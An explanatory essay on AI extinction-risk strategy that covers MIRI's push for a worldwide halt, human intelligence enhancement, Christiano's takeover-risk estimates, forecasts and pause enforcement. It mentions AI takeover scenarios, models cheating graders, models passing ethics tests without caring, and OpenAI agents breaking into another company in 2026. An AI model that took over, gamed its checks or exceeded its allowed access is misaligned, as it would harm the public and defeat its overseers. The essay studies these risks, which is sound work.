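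In a 2022 discussion of Yudkowsky's document on operational adequacy, Bensinger said that Yudkowsky and Soares knew of no new research direction promising enough to spend their own time on. Bensinger still believed that trying to solve alignment was the most useful thing the world could do. Yudkowsky had sounded bleaker on 1 April that year, when he announced, ostensibly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" (Kraus, 2025).

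MIRI (2024) announced in January that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. Its leaders had become less hopeful about a technical solution, while politicians and the public had taken warnings of extinction more seriously than they expected. They still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but every other plan they knew of looked worse. Their colleague Lisa Thiergart disagreed. She thought MIRI could contribute more through research in the long run, and that regulators and developers would respond better to technical evidence than to philosophical arguments aimed at the public. In May, MIRI (2024) said its new objective was to convince the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI worldwide.

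Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to a wider public in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with roughly today's techniques and understanding. The book became a bestseller, and MIRI (2025) reports that several members of Congress said it had influenced their thinking, though MIRI considers it too early to judge the book's effect. MIRI still supports a small amount of technical alignment research.

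### The argument in four premises

MIRI's essay *The Problem*, from the same year, gives the reasoning at more length. It comes down to four premises:

1. Developers may build a superintelligence within a few years.
2. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would wipe out humanity.
3. Nobody can reliably give it the right goals with present methods, and there would be no second attempt.
4. Finding better methods would take much longer than a few years, however much money developers spent.

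If all four are true, even a careful developer would fail on the present schedule. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments act aggressively and soon.

The premise about time matters most for preparation. MIRI thinks alignment could easily take several generations of researchers, and it doesn't expect a well-funded crash programme to shorten this. For such a programme to work, somebody would have to search a crowd of people with strong reasons to oversell their own ideas and pick out the few experts who can recognise a fatal flaw. Those experts would then need the power to reject every proposal, possibly for years. This extends Yudkowsky's older argument that people who lack the rare skill cannot recognise it.

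Few critics now deny that superintelligence could arrive within years, but some doubt that it would arrive in one jump. A reader of MIRI's essay *The Problem* objected to its claim that once AI can do a task at all, it very soon far outperforms any human. Computers, for example, played chess for decades before one beat the world champion. A defender of the essay's main point conceded that the claim was exaggerated. If AI improves gradually, developers will see more of its failures while they can still correct them, which weakens the premise that they get only one attempt.

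Other critics reject the estimate of how long the research would take. A commenter on MIRI's 2024 announcement thought people might solve the technical problem within ten years, perhaps much sooner. By this commenter's count, only 10–20 people had ever tried an original approach, and many of them shared the same assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem was too hard. Physicists in the late nineteenth century also seemed stuck until Einstein dropped an assumption that nearly all of them shared. This is a good reason to doubt that alignment must take generations, but nobody can predict when such a discovery will come, so it would be unwise to rely on one in the next two years.

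### Stopping first

MIRI's most immediate proposal is an "off switch", the ability to halt frontier AI development if governments decide to. Governments would need to know who is doing the work, track the specialised chips it requires, confine it to a limited number of monitored sites, and agree in advance who could order a shutdown and how it would happen. A government that rejects MIRI's forecast might still want this for smaller emergencies. Bayesian Investor's *Comments on MIRI's The Problem* (2025), for example, strongly supports the off switch but has doubts about a long halt.

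MIRI thinks the halt would have to be worldwide, because any country that carried on could kill everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose terms under which countries would stop dangerous advances but people could keep using today's safe applications.

Others would rather slow development than stop it. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan for the United States and China to agree to a verified slowdown. Companies in several countries would make their systems more capable gradually, over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project favours a plan to pause development once AI outperforms top human experts, which in his scenario happens in the mid-2030s. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained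 unsolved. Kokotajlo thinks alignment is probably solvable but doesn't expect people to solve it in time.

Extra years would help even if alignment needs only capable people. In the earlier hypothetical example, the number of senior researchers would double every four years if nobody left, so after a ten-year halt there would be between five and six times as many. But Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that more researchers like today's would be enough.

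### Making more capable researchers

MIRI reported that by 2024 both men thought people should not attempt alignment at their current level of intelligence. They wanted to enhance human intelligence first and leave alignment to the enhanced people.

The book's online supplement, *Why would making humans smarter help?*, gives Yudkowsky and Soares's reasons. They think the problem is solvable, but that human researchers are bad at knowing whether they have solved it, just as alchemists were often sure they were close to making gold. Most sciences can survive such overconfidence because experiments eventually expose the mistakes, but a mistaken theory of alignment might kill everyone before it was corrected. Einstein worked out general relativity from very little evidence, which shows that a person can sometimes get a theory right by careful thought. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one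 or two steps beyond him would notice their own rationalisations and expect to succeed only when they really would.

Such people would also have human brains and feelings, so others could judge their motives more easily than an AI's. The supplement presents enhancement as the most promising of several options, but says it may not work. It also says that enhancement can't win a race, because a large number of enhanced researchers would need years or decades to work on alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want the halt to come first.

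### What could the biology deliver?

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen (2024) sets a goal of having many people whose problem-solving ability is seven standard deviations above average. About one person in a trillion would reach that level by chance, and fewer than a trillion people have ever lived.

He thinks most methods fall short. Editing genes in adult brains might add two or three standard deviations at best, because many of the relevant genes act in childhood. Linking distant parts of a brain electronically would probably take more than a million connections, while current implants provide fewer than ten thousand. A computer simulation of a human brain might help, but a half-successful attempt could produce a dangerous AI.

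Benson-Tilsen's preferred method is to create embryos with many of the genetic variants that are more common in people with high IQs. Genetic scores based on these variants explain a little more than a ninth of the differences in IQ between people. The expected gain is the amount of selection on the score multiplied by the square root of that share. For an embryo selected to be ten standard deviations above average on the score:

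10 × √(1/9) ≈ 3.3

That is 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 IQ points, which would be an enormous gain for one child but is less than half of Benson-Tilsen's goal of seven. Reaching seven would take a score that explained about half of the differences in IQ, since 0.7² is 0.49. With a 50-point gain, a child of average parents would have an IQ of about 150. If IQs follow the usual bell curve, roughly four million people alive today have an IQ at least that high. A child of exceptional parents would start from a higher baseline. The calculation also assumes that the variants' effects keep adding up far beyond anything researchers have observed. And IQ is only a rough guide to the abilities that alignment might need, as Benson-Tilsen acknowledges.

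The main scientific obstacle is epigenetic. An embryo needs the right chemical marks on its DNA to switch genes on and off as it develops, and nobody yet knows how to give an engineered cell those marks reliably. In the comments on *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, someone who works on gene editing guessed that the whole technique was 5–8 years away. If the first children started research at 25, that would be about 30–33 years after the guess. Another commenter, who had studied enhancement for several years before moving to alignment, thought there wasn't enough time for even one generation.

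Laboratory work is at a much earlier stage. In June 2026, researchers at Columbia University reported changing single letters of DNA in human embryos not intended for pregnancy (Gefen, 2026, *Scientists edited DNA in human embryos*). Their method should damage DNA less than older methods. Safely changing hundreds of variants in a future child would be far harder.

The ethical objections are serious too. A child cannot consent to the changes and might have to live with mistakes. Chicken breeders made their birds far heavier than wild ones and accepted a good deal of ill health as a result. One commenter who had been through psychosis feared that an extreme mind might suffer in extreme ways. The gene-editing specialist replied that scientists could also select for health and mental stability.

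In *Experts call human-embryo-editing study a 'gateway' to ethically questionable uses*, Dattaro (2026) reports wider concern about where the Columbia research could lead. Fairness is part of that concern, since some families already pay for a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford, as D'Agostino (2026) describes in *Optimized Offspring*. Yudkowsky and Soares also concede that people could reasonably fear a power grab by a team of engineered geniuses.

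More intelligent people might also build dangerous AI sooner. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Benson-Tilsen, who writes online as tsvibt, expects extra intelligence to help safety more than it helps people build powerful AI, because developers who only want a powerful AI can learn by trial and error, while those who want a safe one may have to get it right by thinking. He also hopes that brighter AI researchers would see the danger and stop. That looks doubtful, since by Coxon's account Anthropic's staff understand the danger and are racing anyway.

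### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano looks to AI systems for the extra intelligence. He was more hopeful than Yudkowsky in 2022, but has since become much more pessimistic about the immediate future. In November 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board, but was speaking for himself.

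He put the risk of an AI takeover within the year closer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. If a takeover that soon would require a superintelligence, a 10% risk and a one-in-three chance of building one imply that about three in ten such systems would take over within the year:

0.10 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 0.3

Christiano expects better graders and fixes for cheating to keep working for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Several approaches together might still have a good chance, since three independent ones with a 40% chance each would give a 78% chance that at least one worked. But they could easily fail for the same reason, and a developer would have to know which one had worked before relying on it to control a superintelligence. Christiano's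 remaining hope is that AI systems will find the solution while rapidly improving themselves, which makes the doubts about automated research more urgent.

He wants developers to pause algorithmic progress, the discovery of better methods for building AI, until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise China could steal a system while it is rapidly improving. If the developer then saw its own models going wrong, it would find it very hard to stop, because China could continue.

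This is a much smaller demand than MIRI's. A developer could meet it by improving its security, and outsiders could test whether it had. MIRI wants the halt to last until scientists agree that they can build superintelligence without destroying humanity, and nobody knows when that would be.

### How much time is left?

The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts that same month. In Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), all the forecasters expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development much, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

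Their main evidence was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which they took to mean that AI was speeding up the company's progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been less than 4% in even their most aggressive forecast. They then estimated in several ways when the superhuman researcher would arrive, and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The estimates agree fairly well, but several of them depend on data from the same company. METR would not have been surprised if overall progress were only 1.3 times the historical rate.

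Preparing people takes longer than most of these forecasts allow. Nobody seems to have measured how long it takes to train a senior alignment researcher, so the middle row below combines 10–16 months of courses and fellowships with the four years of supervised work assumed earlier. The last row starts from the gene-editing specialist's guess.

| Preparation that starts in January 2027 | Time needed | Ready |
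|---|---|---|
| Retrain people who are senior in another field | 6–24 months | Mid-2027 to end of 2028 |
| Train beginners until they can supervise others | About 5 years | Late 2031 to mid-2032 |
| Develop the technique, then raise enhanced researchers | 30–33 years | 2057–2060 |

If the forecasters are right, nearly everyone who will lead safety work when the superhuman AI researcher arrives is already a senior researcher in some field. A developer could still move its own engineers to safety work or retrain senior people from elsewhere, but it could no longer expect many of this year's beginners to become leaders in time.

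Training beginners may still be useful, because a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts before 2028 leaves a 35–65% chance that it won't. Forecasts also change quickly. In autumn 2023, MIRI researchers' median estimate was that AGI would arrive in nine years, in 2032, which is about when people who start training now would be ready to lead. Any successful slowdown would make these trainees even more useful.

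### Is learning step by step working?

Some researchers think the argument for a halt underestimates ordinary progress. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. He told Transformer that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from it, because no new model will suddenly be powerful enough to take over. New models are expensive to train, they improve fairly slowly during training, and progress so far has been very smooth.

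He also thinks models learn to understand human values from the text they are trained on. Leading researchers were still debating in 2019 whether AI could ever do this. MIRI replies that a model can answer an ethics test correctly without caring about what is right. Understanding is still useful, because developers can't easily train a model to follow principles it doesn't understand.

Events since 2022 support Garriga-Alonso's view on failures that people can see. OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July 2026, and researchers were able to study what went wrong. Ryan Greenblatt has found that basic methods for overseeing stronger models with weaker ones work better than he expected, but he expects many things to stop working once models far exceed human ability.

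The new evidence on speed is harder to reconcile with this optimism. If progress is now twice as fast, developers have half as long to learn from each generation before they train the next. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, takes a middle position. He told Reed (2026) in June that the companies' alignment plans might work, but that there was no compelling evidence they would keep working in the move from human-level AI to superintelligence. A developer could therefore make good progress at every earlier step and still lack the evidence it needed for that move.

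### Could anyone enforce a halt?

Even people who would like a long halt often doubt that it could last. One participant in the enhancement debate could "barely see a route to a ban", and saw no way to stop reckless groups from building AGI within ten or twenty years. Inspectors can look for large data centres full of specialised chips, but as researchers find more efficient methods, a dangerous project will need fewer chips and become easier to hide. A lasting agreement would therefore also have to restrict research on algorithms, some of which a few people can do in private on ordinary computers.

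If only the most careful developers stopped, others would take the lead. How bad this would be depends on whether the careful ones could have built a safe system. MIRI thinks they couldn't, so it sees little value in having them finish first. Someone who gives Anthropic or Google a reasonable chance would consider the loss much greater. Both can support an agreement that binds everybody. MIRI has collected Chinese statements from 2017 onward that show a willingness to engage on AI governance. These are encouraging, but they are weak evidence that China would accept inspections or a halt.

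A very long pause has its own dangers. It would delay any medical and economic benefits of advanced AI. One participant in the same sceptical debate raised the possibility that dictatorships could use existing technology to make themselves permanent, so that more of the world would fall under them over the decades. Another participant replied that the world had been growing freer and richer, and that AI was the greater danger.

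### Safety research without new models

A halt would also deprive safety researchers of new models to study. If some failures appear only in systems more capable than today's, nobody could observe them during a halt. If the halt came too early, researchers might spend years on theories that experiments on a more capable model would have quickly disproved.

But researchers still have much to learn from the models they already have. They can't reliably predict which training will carry over to new situations, and they could work on that for years with existing systems. A halt would also let them use computing power that now goes to capabilities research, if governments allowed it. The objection is stronger against a complete stop than against the slower plans, which would still give researchers new models and enough time to study each one before the next.

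Any agreement would therefore need to specify which experiments could continue and who could run them, and include a plan for using the time it gained. The gene-editing specialist thought the most likely solution to alignment was still "smart people working on it NOW", but worried that the world might get a pause and have no idea what to do with it.
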